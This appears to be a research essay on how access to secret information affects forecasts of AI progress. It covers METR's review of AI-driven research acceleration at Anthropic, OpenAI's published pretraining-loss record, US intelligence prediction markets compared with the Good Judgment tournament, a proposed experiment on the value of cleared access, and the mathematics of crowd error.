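The timing error had practical consequences, because an official who believed the capability was years away would have seen less reason to hurry with safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts thought two kinds of safeguard together would bring the risk back close to its original level: keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against misuse, and making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

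Participants in the institute's earlier tournament, held from June to October 2022, also underestimated progress in mathematics. The 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard.

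OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in about August 2022, and this was still secret at the time of the tournament. But knowing it need not have changed the forecast much. If the superforecasters' uncertainty about the date had a standard deviation of five years, moving their estimates seven months earlier would have raised their probability only from 2.3% to about 3%. To get the answer right, they needed to expect much faster progress over the following three years, and no document OpenAI had could have settled whether that would happen.

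### How METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts

In November 2026, two disclosures gave outsiders facts that companies had kept secret. The first was METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

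The estimate is uncertain because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders had to decide how far to trust METR's reading of documents they couldn't see.

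Many of them changed their forecasts anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had published new estimates less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even the most aggressive of the group's earlier models had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

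The group had also been forecasting when AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They named the report as the largest single reason for the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards earlier dates.

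The report changed the forecasters' view of how quickly AI was improving, which affects every later date. Learning that progress has doubled in speed can move the answer to a question about 2029 by years, while correcting for a known two-month lead would change it little.

Some of the evidence was already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the safety document for its Opus 5.5 model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz had taken such statements seriously and changed little after the report. Others had discounted them, perhaps because they came from the company,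 but believed METR when it reached a similar conclusion, so they learned largely that someone independent had checked.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss record

The second disclosure came on November 22, when OpenAI published measurements of its pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity.

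According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

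*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new line rests on less than a year of data, so this comparison illustrates what is at stake rather than giving a good forecast.

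People disagree about how much of this was new. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research, and OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. On this view, the jump came from OpenAI fixing its problems and quickly catching up, and progress should slow once it has caught up. If AI is driving the improvement instead, the loss should keep falling rapidly. The next few models should help settle the question if OpenAI keeps publishing their losses.

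The record weakened the popular belief that pretraining had plateaued. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining was still producing gains. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

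A more basic problem is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among open reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. A forecaster who saw only the loss record would therefore miss much of the progress.

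Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss figures break from their earlier trend, but two general indices of capability do not. To explain the difference, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. A forecaster of cyberattacks should probably give the loss figures some weight as evidence that better models are coming, but give much more weight to direct tests of cyber skill.

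One company's disclosure may encourage another's. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own loss curve, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a response in kind. Outsiders can now compare the two companies' trends, but comparing the raw values is unwise because the test data and methods differ.

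### Whether insiders forecast better

Insiders know more than informed outsiders, but there seems to be no published study comparing the accuracy of the two groups' AI forecasts. The best comparisons of forecasters with and without access to secrets come from US intelligence and concern world events, while the evidence from AI companies is limited to scattered cases.

Insiders can still be surprised by AI developments and misjudge what competitors know. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people had expected, including employees of US companies. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies had discovered the method behind its reasoning models.

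Anthropic's surveys of its staff provide a better case for insiders. The AI Futures Project reports that employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo used a figure of 2, partly because staff probably overestimate the benefit and partly because an experiment by METR had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. (METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.)

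The choice between those figures depends on how far to believe the staff, and it moves the date of full coding automation by eight months in the group's simplest model. That is over three times the lead that Buck estimates. In the model, the speedup minus one doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated when the speedup reaches 20. If the speedup starts at 2, that difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the speedup starts at 4, the difference has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes 2.7 doublings, or about 13 months.

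After METR's report, the higher figures looked more plausible. Cotra reasoned that AI would have to speed up researchers' work far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. Her rough estimate was about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff were informally reporting by then. This agreement supports the higher figures, but less than it seems to, because METR's evidence also came from inside Anthropic.

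A company raising money benefits if investors think its research is moving quickly, while a company that has promised extra precautions above some threshold benefits from reporting a result just below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about its speedup in August. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, it put the central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

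As measurements, 1.97 and 2 are almost the same, but 2 was the company's threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording had left out much of the uncertainty that a forecaster would most want to know.

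Employees may have different motives from their employer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerous gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Their alarm is evidence, but it doesn't show what a typical employee thinks, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Asking a random sample of staff for private, dated probabilities would avoid much of this problem and let researchers check whether insiders forecast well.

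### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power from physical evidence. Analysts can use satellite images of a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical connections to estimate how much electricity its chips use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site supplies 300 megawatts to its computers and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server. The site can run 200,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 90 days of training would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, several times the threshold in California's law.

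Chip sales provide a check on this. If a manufacturer reports $30 billion in sales of a chip that costs $30,000, it has sold about a million of them, so its customers can't have received more than about a million in total. Neither method shows how a company divides its chips among training new models, running experiments and serving customers.

These methods are better for tracking general trends than for detecting a particular hidden model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a company 2.5 months ahead of the trend would be using only about 40% more than expected, and analysts working from photographs could easily miss the difference. Photographs also don't show better algorithms. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in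 training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so someone counting chips would probably have missed that acceleration.

Economic data can hint at how fast algorithms are improving. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at benchmark results, company revenue and the price of computing power. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip becomes more valuable and its rental price should rise. Rental prices may have been rising, but growing demand for existing models could also raise them. Revenue is ambiguous too, since Anthropic's rapid growth partly reflected its catching up with OpenAI.

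Released models are the best source outsiders have. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used only released models and found a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth showed none, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's more recent acceleration is also visible in its released models. OpenAI's models changed in a similar way when reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same method later.

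Mowshowitz notes that results from the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old speed. The internal models' results make that explanation harder to defend, but they raise the estimated speedup by a fairly small amount, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The secret evidence matters more for explaining why progress sped up, and therefore for predicting whether the faster pace will continue, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI.

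Outsiders can test open models on any skill they care about, not just those with published scores. Epoch AI finds that the best open models of 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If companies' internal models are another two months ahead, outside testers can examine capabilities that the leading companies had about six months earlier. This estimate is rougher for a specific skill such as writing exploits, where the gap may be larger or smaller than for general ability.

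## What US intelligence learned from classified forecasting

For about ten years, US intelligence analysts with access to secrets bet play money on world events. For part of that time, the government also funded a public tournament in which thousands of people answered many of the same questions using only public information. The best public forecasts were about a third more accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the difference probably came from how the two projects combined their forecasts, although the result is popularly described as amateurs beating professionals who could read secrets.

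### The analysts' market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a top-secret computer network from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Only government intelligence analysts could use it. They traded with points that had no cash value, chose which questions to answer, and could explain their reasoning to one another. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) puts the number of frequent participants at several hundred.

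In a market this small, buyers have trouble finding sellers. If an analyst knows that a price of 50% is too low but nobody wants to sell, the price doesn't move and the forecast doesn't reflect what the analyst knows. The intelligence market avoided this problem with an automated trader that always offers a price, using a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, raising the price from *p* to *q* costs *b* × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)) points, where *b* is a number the operator chooses.

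With *b* set at 100, an analyst who raises the price from 50% to 80% pays about 92 points. The analyst gains 47 points if the event happens and loses the 92 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects to gain about 19 points. Stopping at any other price would lower that expected gain. With *b* at 20, the same move costs only 18 points, so one overconfident analyst can easily swing the forecast. If *b* is very large, people may run short of points before they can correct a bad price.

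The formula was a reasonable choice. In a randomized experiment described in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets using this rule were more accurate than markets where people traded only with one another. But an automated trader can't supply knowledge that the participants lack, and secrecy rules keep most potential participants out. The market closed after ten years. Such efforts failed for bureaucratic reasons, according to Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*.

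### The public tournament

The public tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the intelligence agencies, paid for it and selected five university and industry teams (Good Authority, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*). Each team found its own forecasters and could combine their answers however it liked. The intelligence agencies chose more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) explains that IARPA judged the teams by Brier scores accumulated over time, so a team gained by being right early as well as at the end.

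The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Its researchers trained many of their forecasters in probability and in avoiding common biases, and put some of them in teams. By the project's own figures, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Each year the researchers also picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and had them work together. The superforecasters kept outperforming other forecasters in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

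Most of the participants had no professional reason to follow the subjects they forecast, but calling them amateurs is a little misleading because they were not a random sample of the public. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events. They found that the group was above average in both intelligence and political knowledge.

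Finally, the project used a formula to combine the forecasts. The most successful version, All Surveys Logit, took the latest answers from selected forecasters, weighted them by each person's record, expertise and scores on psychological tests, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit the improvement in accuracy to better forecasters, psychological interventions and better algorithms.

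Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says the project's forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams. All five teams worked without classified information, so recruitment and method can evidently produce large differences among teams with the same kind of access.

### How the two compared

Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues compared the two projects in a paper that circulated but was not published. They used 139 questions that ran on both platforms between fall 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market scored about 0.23 and Good Judgment's best method scored about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower before rounding. The fullest public discussion is *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a research consultancy's review of the evidence.

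Goldstein's group calculated a Brier score for every day a question was open, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions. This method rewards early accuracy, but it can also reward exaggerated forecasts when a question may close early.

Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a treaty within 100 days, and everyone knows they could sign only at a summit on day 10. A forecaster thinks the chance is 20%. If the countries sign, the question closes and the forecasts from the first ten days make up the whole score. If they don't, the question stays open for another 90 days, when the forecaster can safely say 0%, so the first ten days count for only a tenth of the score. Honestly saying 20% before the summit gives an expected score of 0.13, while saying 71% gives 0.06 (lower is better).

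Real questions are rarely this extreme. But Good Judgment rewarded people in its polls according to this measure, so they may have learned to adjust their forecasts to it. Traders in both projects' markets earned points under a rule without the flaw. This difference could explain some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.15, though nobody seems to have calculated how much.

Goldstein's group also chose the winning formula after seeing the results of about twenty, which usually makes the best one look slightly better than it is. But several other Good Judgment methods came within 2% of the winner, so lucky selection can't explain much of a gap of nearly 35%.

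Good Judgment would have lost to, tied with or beaten the analysts' market depending on how it combined its forecasters' opinions into a single number. On the same questions, the plain average of its forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market, and its own prediction market did about as well.

When both groups used prediction markets, forecasters without access to classified information did about as well as analysts who had it. Most of Good Judgment's lead appeared only when it switched from a market to a weighted poll. If the analysts had also used a weighted poll and improved by the same amount, they too would have scored about 0.15, but no one tested this. Good Judgment's polls also included several dozen superforecasters, so some of the improvement over its market may have come from better forecasters.

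Classified information could still be useful even though the markets tied, because the groups differed in several ways that could have hidden its value. Good Judgment paid its forecasters, though only with $150 in gift cards for a year's work. Analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from their jobs. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, suggested in comments on the review by technicalities and colleagues that analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been guessing at the price of the ruble. Ruhl also pointed to experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. An analyst who does this could become less accurate after reading a secret report.

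### The 30% claim

The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30% is older than Goldstein's results. On November 1, 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications. Ruhl says somebody leaked the figure. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the figure must have come mainly from other data, perhaps the year before. The Washington Times (2014) repeated it the following April, citing NPR, and applied it to the top 1% of forecasters.

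Later writers, including some of the Good Judgment Project's own researchers in a 2017 article, cited Goldstein's study for the claim, whose 34.7% figure seemed to confirm it. Karvetski (2021) also credited superforecasters with an advantage of more than 30% in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment.

Goldstein's study found that one public project's best way of combining forecasts beat one classified market by about 35% in one year. The project's score of 0.15 came from a formula applied to a pool of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, and the classified market's score of 0.23 came from market prices. Neither number is the score of a typical superforecaster or a typical analyst, so the study can't support the claim in this form.

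Good Judgment has accepted most of this. In a reply to the review, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, a director and a senior vice president at the company, acknowledged that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They wrote that the company had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that superforecasters didn't have their own prediction market until the tournament's fourth year.

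In the fourth year, the superforecasters' market and the All Surveys Logit formula were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. The formula had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before. This indirect comparison suggests that a superforecasters' market would have beaten the analysts' market too.

This is suggestive, but it combines results from different years and different questions, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The company also sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if customers believe the stronger claim. At the end of its reply, it credits the 34.7% to "Superforecasting methods", although most of the people in the pool were not superforecasters.

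In the fourth year, superforecasters trading play money matched the weighted poll without any formula to correct them, which weakens the idea that the analysts' market did badly simply because it was a market. A market of carefully selected analysts might have done much better than one open to anyone with a login. The studies from those years can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the people.

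Evidence from outside the tournament is also mixed. Atanasov, Dana and their colleagues found that Good Judgment's polls did at least as well as its markets once the researchers weighted the answers. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi studied a real-money market that ran in 2023 and 2024. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, they suggest that a well-designed market may on average be more accurate than a poll. Real money could be the reason, but the earlier research that technicalities and colleagues cite is inconclusive. One comparison of real and play money found no significant difference for American football, while another found that real money helped for subjects other than sports.

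The choice between the two formats probably doesn't make a large difference to accuracy by itself. For a small group handling secrets, a poll has the advantage of working even if only ten people answer.

### The market against written reports

Most intelligence analysts write reports rather than forecast by trading, and Stastny and Lehner tested the market against such reports. They turned statements from 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014 into 99 questions, which administrators posted on the market. Each report gave the agreed view of respected specialists from several agencies.

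The reports seldom gave numbers. Their writers might typically say that they "cannot rule out" that one armed group will confront another. So Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts, who had not written the reports, to read them and state the probability that each one implied. The analysts gave their own forecasts before reading. Afterwards they estimated what each report implied in light of recent events, and then updated their own forecasts. Between one and four of the five answered each question.

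The probabilities that readers drew from the reports missed the actual outcome by an average of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market's probabilities. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens, for example, misses by 0.30. The difference of 0.114 between the reports and the market is far too large to be due to chance.

Readers often inferred very different probabilities from the same report. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. An official who read one of these reports could presumably have concluded either that an event was likely or that it was unlikely, so part of the reports' error comes from their wording.

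Newer information does not seem to be the main reason the market was more accurate than the readers. The market's traders could use news that appeared after the reports were written, since questions went up 13 to 237 days later. But allowing for recent events reduced the readers' average error only from 0.416 to 0.394, about a fifth of the gap with the market. If newer information had been the main cause, the market's lead should also have grown with the delay. Instead, the lead was largest, at 0.170, for delays of 10 to 35 days and almost disappeared for delays of more than 50 days.

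Neither source was well calibrated. Of the 15 events that the market gave a 60% to 80% chance, only four happened. Of the 24 events that readers put in the same range based on the reports, eight happened. The market was more reliable at the extremes. All six events that it put above 80% happened, and only one of the 33 that it put below 20% did.

These counts show that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, which makes both sets of forecasts look worse. Giving every event a 0% chance would have produced an average error of 0.18, well below the market's 0.302. Absolute error favors that kind of forecast, but the Brier score would also have been about 0.18, slightly better than the market's 0.188. A forecaster who always says no is useless for warning anyone, but the comparison shows that "more accurate than intelligence reports" was a low standard on these questions, and that both analysts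 and traders expected far too many events to happen.

The reports may have been more useful as evidence than as forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast away from a report's conclusion after reading it. One reader began at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. The change improved the forecast in 32 of the 37 cases. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that an outsider may sometimes learn more from the details of a secret assessment than from its conclusion.

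### Mandel's objection

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, accepts that the market beat the readers' interpretations but doubts that those interpretations represented the reports. Each reader had just given a personal forecast of the same event on the same scale, and might have found it hard to set aside. The personal and implied probabilities correlated at 0.52. Readers who forecast well also interpreted the reports more accurately, and the correlation across the five readers was 0.98. In Mandel's view, the study compared the market with five individual analysts.

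That comparison is much less favorable to the market. The table gives the average errors from both papers, along with those of two simple rules, calculated from the number of events that happened.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the reports implied | 0.416 | 0.252 |
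| The same, allowing for recent events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | Not reported | 0.150 |
| 0% for every event | about 0.18 | about 0.18 |
| 18% for every event | about 0.30 | about 0.15 |

Single analysts who hadn't yet read the report did about as well as the whole market by Brier score. Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from prediction markets. He adds that the market had other advantages over reports, because traders chose their own questions, updated when they liked and got clear feedback, while report writers had to cover the topics their managers gave them and faced more pressure over mistakes.

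His objection is strong, but parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. The correlation of 0.98 is less striking because the five readers it is based on didn't all answer the same questions. The most accurate gave 75 forecasts and the least accurate gave 33. A reader who happened to get hard questions would have scored badly on both kinds of forecast. The correlation of 0.52 is also roughly what one might expect if the readers' forecasts and the reports both reflected sensible responses to the same events.

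The score of 0.150 after reading calls for particular caution because there may be an error in the data or the table. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 for it, which is about as large as possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. It would mean nearly all the updated forecasts were 0% or 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the reader who settled on 25%. The tie before reading doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the measure, since the market was clearly ahead on absolute error.

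Lehner and Stastny published a reply in 2019, but their original paper had already answered part of the objection. Earlier studies had required experts to state numbers, which they don't normally do, and critics could call that unfair too. Stastny and Lehner wanted to judge reports in the form officials receive, and accepted that drawing numbers from words would be imprecise. They also acknowledged that the readers' own opinions had some influence, but considered it small.

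This defense of the method is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a reader gets from a report, but less convincing if the aim is to test how much the authors knew. Researchers could have settled the matter by asking the authors for their private probabilities, or by using readers who had never made their own forecasts on the same questions.

### Political events and hidden technical facts

These studies are the best available evidence on forecasting with secrets, but they are a poor guide to how much secrets help in forecasting AI capabilities. They asked about elections, conflicts, treaties and prices, and often no document could have settled the question in advance because the people involved hadn't yet decided what to do. But when a company already has a model that can break into well-defended computers, a single page of test results may reveal most of the answer.

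The questions also needed answers that would become public. The market's administrators normally settled them using reports from the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, or at least two independent reports. Events covered by the news have often produced a good deal of public evidence a month beforehand, so secret information may add little to forecasts of them. But newspapers may never report that a company has an undisclosed model with a dangerous capability, and there may be almost no public evidence of it before a leak. The studies therefore probably understate how much access to secret information helps with questions like the one about a developer's unreleased model.

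Analysts could also be cleared to use the market without knowing the relevant secret. An analyst on a top-secret network still has no access to most compartments, so some traders may have known no more about a question than a careful newspaper reader. Those who did know something might have hesitated to trade on it because they feared the price would reveal it. Goldstein's study can't show how often traders lacked the secret or held back. An AI company would have the same problem if it let all its staff bet on a project that only a few of them knew about.

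Insiders might still do poorly on technical questions. They could overvalue their secrets, as analysts may have done, or predict too many dramatic events, as happened in both the market and the reports. We can't tell from this evidence how much seeing the secret would improve the same person's forecasts.

### An experiment that would measure the value of access

To find that out, researchers would have to vary access while keeping the people and the questions the same. Suppose an agency recruits 60 analysts and writes 200 questions about foreign technical programs, each with a file of secret evidence and a file of public evidence. For each analyst, a computer randomly picks 100 questions on which the analyst reads both files. On the other 100, the analyst reads the public file and extra public material as long as the secret file, so that the effect of having secrets isn't confused with the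 effect of reading more.

The analysts would state their probabilities privately, without discussing them. They would also say whether they already knew any of the secret evidence, and the researchers would exclude forecasts from those who did. Each question would have about 30 forecasts from analysts with access to the secret evidence and 30 from analysts without it. A separate panel that knows the answers, or will learn them by a fixed date, would decide what was true.

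The researchers could combine each set of 30 with both a plain average and a weighted formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain average scores 0.20 without access and 0.17 with it, and the weighted formula scores 0.16 without access and 0.14 with it. Access would improve the score by 0.03 under the plain average and 0.02 under the weighted formula. Switching to the weighted formula would improve it by 0.04 without access and 0.03 with it. An agency with those results should improve its formula before paying to clear more people. Goldstein's study lacks the fourth of these scores because nobody applied the weighted formula to forecasts from people with access to secrets.

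Two hundred questions is about right for an effect of that size. If the benefit of access averages 0.03 and has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, a study needs about (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.03)² = 196 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. If the average benefit is 0.06, about 50 questions are enough. Adding analysts helps less than adding questions, because the analysts can all be wrong about the same event.

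Another group could receive public material labeled as secret. If their forecasts moved further than those of people who read the same material unlabeled, the difference would measure how much analysts overvalue secrecy. Agencies might well refuse to put false labels on documents. Mandel's own proposal would be easier to add. Some analysts would express likelihood in the agencies' seven approved phrases and others in numbers, and comparing the two groups would show how much less accurate forecasts are when given in phrases.

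The main drawback is that dozens of people would see secrets they don't need for their jobs. An AI company could more easily run a smaller version with staff who are about to join a restricted project anyway. Before they join, they would all forecast the new model's scores on tests due in the next few weeks. For each question, a random half of them would first see the model's early test results. The forecasts could be scored quickly, and the secrets would stay among people on the project or about to join it.

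## Choosing a small cleared pool, a broad crowd or both

Most organizations will have to choose their forecasters before anyone runs such an experiment. A rough calculation suggests that ten people who can see the secret will forecast more accurately than a thousand who can't if the secret should change the forecast by more than about 15 percentage points. It will often matter that much for questions about what a company already has, but usually not for questions about the next several years. With enough time, an organization can use both groups and avoid much of the risk of choosing wrongly.

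### Why a bigger crowd soon stops helping

The best probability is the one a perfect reasoner would give after seeing all the evidence, public and secret. Every forecaster misses it by some amount. Part of this error, the shared bias *b*, may be the same for everyone, such as a general habit of expecting AI to improve too slowly. The rest varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of σ, the individual spread. These individual errors may still be correlated, because people read the same news and learned the same methods. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if one person's individual error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone's is always the same.

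If *n* people forecast, the expected squared error of their plain average is

*b*² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The part after *b*² comes from squaring the average of *n* errors, which involves *n*² products. Of these, *n* are one person's error squared, and each averages σ². The other *n*(*n* − 1) are two different people's errors multiplied together, and each averages ρσ². Adding these averages and dividing by *n*² gives the expression above. The group's expected Brier score is this error plus *p*(1 − *p*), an amount no forecaster can avoid, where *p* is the best probability.

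Only the term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks as more people join. The table gives the error with σ = 0.25 and no shared bias.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.0175 | 0.0130 | 0.0126 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0344 | 0.0316 | 0.0313 |
| 0.9 | 0.0625 | 0.0569 | 0.0563 | 0.0563 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 people to 1,000 cuts the crowd's error only from 0.034 to 0.031. Even a much larger crowd can't do better than two people whose errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.2, the same increase cuts the error from 0.0175 to 0.0126. An organization with ten forecasters would gain far more by reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.2 than by recruiting another 990 people like them.

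Correlated errors are hard to notice because they make forecasters agree. If each forecaster's error has standard deviation σ and the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the forecasts within a group is about σ√(1 − ρ). With σ at 25 percentage points, that is 22 points at a correlation of 0.2 and 8 points at 0.9. The group whose members are most likely to be wrong together therefore looks the most certain. An organization can estimate the correlation only from past questions whose outcomes it knows.

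### How much the secret has to be worth

Suppose the errors of ten cleared people have a correlation of 0.5, because they work in similar jobs and read the same reports, while those of a thousand members of the public have a correlation of 0.2. These figures are illustrative guesses. The cleared pool's error is then 0.0344, and the open crowd's is 0.0126 plus the error from not knowing the secret. The cleared pool is more accurate if that added error is more than 0.0218, the square of about 0.15. This means the secret must move the best probability by about 15 percentage points or more, for example from 60% to 75%. If the open crowd's errors were as correlated as the cleared pool's, a shift of 6 points would be enough.

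The insider's lead of about two months gives some realistic cases. The first three rows below use the earlier examples of models approaching a cyber-capability threshold.

| Question | What the secret does | Open crowd's error | Cleared pool's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model cross the harder threshold within 3 years? | Moves the best forecast from 50% to 56% | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| Will one cross the nearer threshold within 3 months? Outsiders know the lead is one month or four. | Moves it from 45% to 31% or 60% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
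| The same, but outsiders ignore the lead | Moves it from 23% to 45% | 0.061 | 0.034 |
| Does a company already have such a model? Public evidence supports 20%. | Settles the question | 0.173 | 0.034 |

The open crowd is much more accurate than the insiders on the three-year question, but much less accurate when a document contains the answer. In the cases between these, a sensible correction for the usual lead makes a large crowd as accurate as ten insiders. The last row understates the insiders' advantage, since people holding a document that contains the answer should make errors much smaller than 0.034.

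A shared bias can reverse these results. In the third row, the cleared pool's error is about 0.027 lower than the open crowd's. If the pool's members all overstate the probability by 20 points, perhaps because they trust the secret information too much, their error rises by 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.074, which is higher than the open crowd's. Overstatement on this scale is possible, since the classified market's traders expected far too many events to happen.

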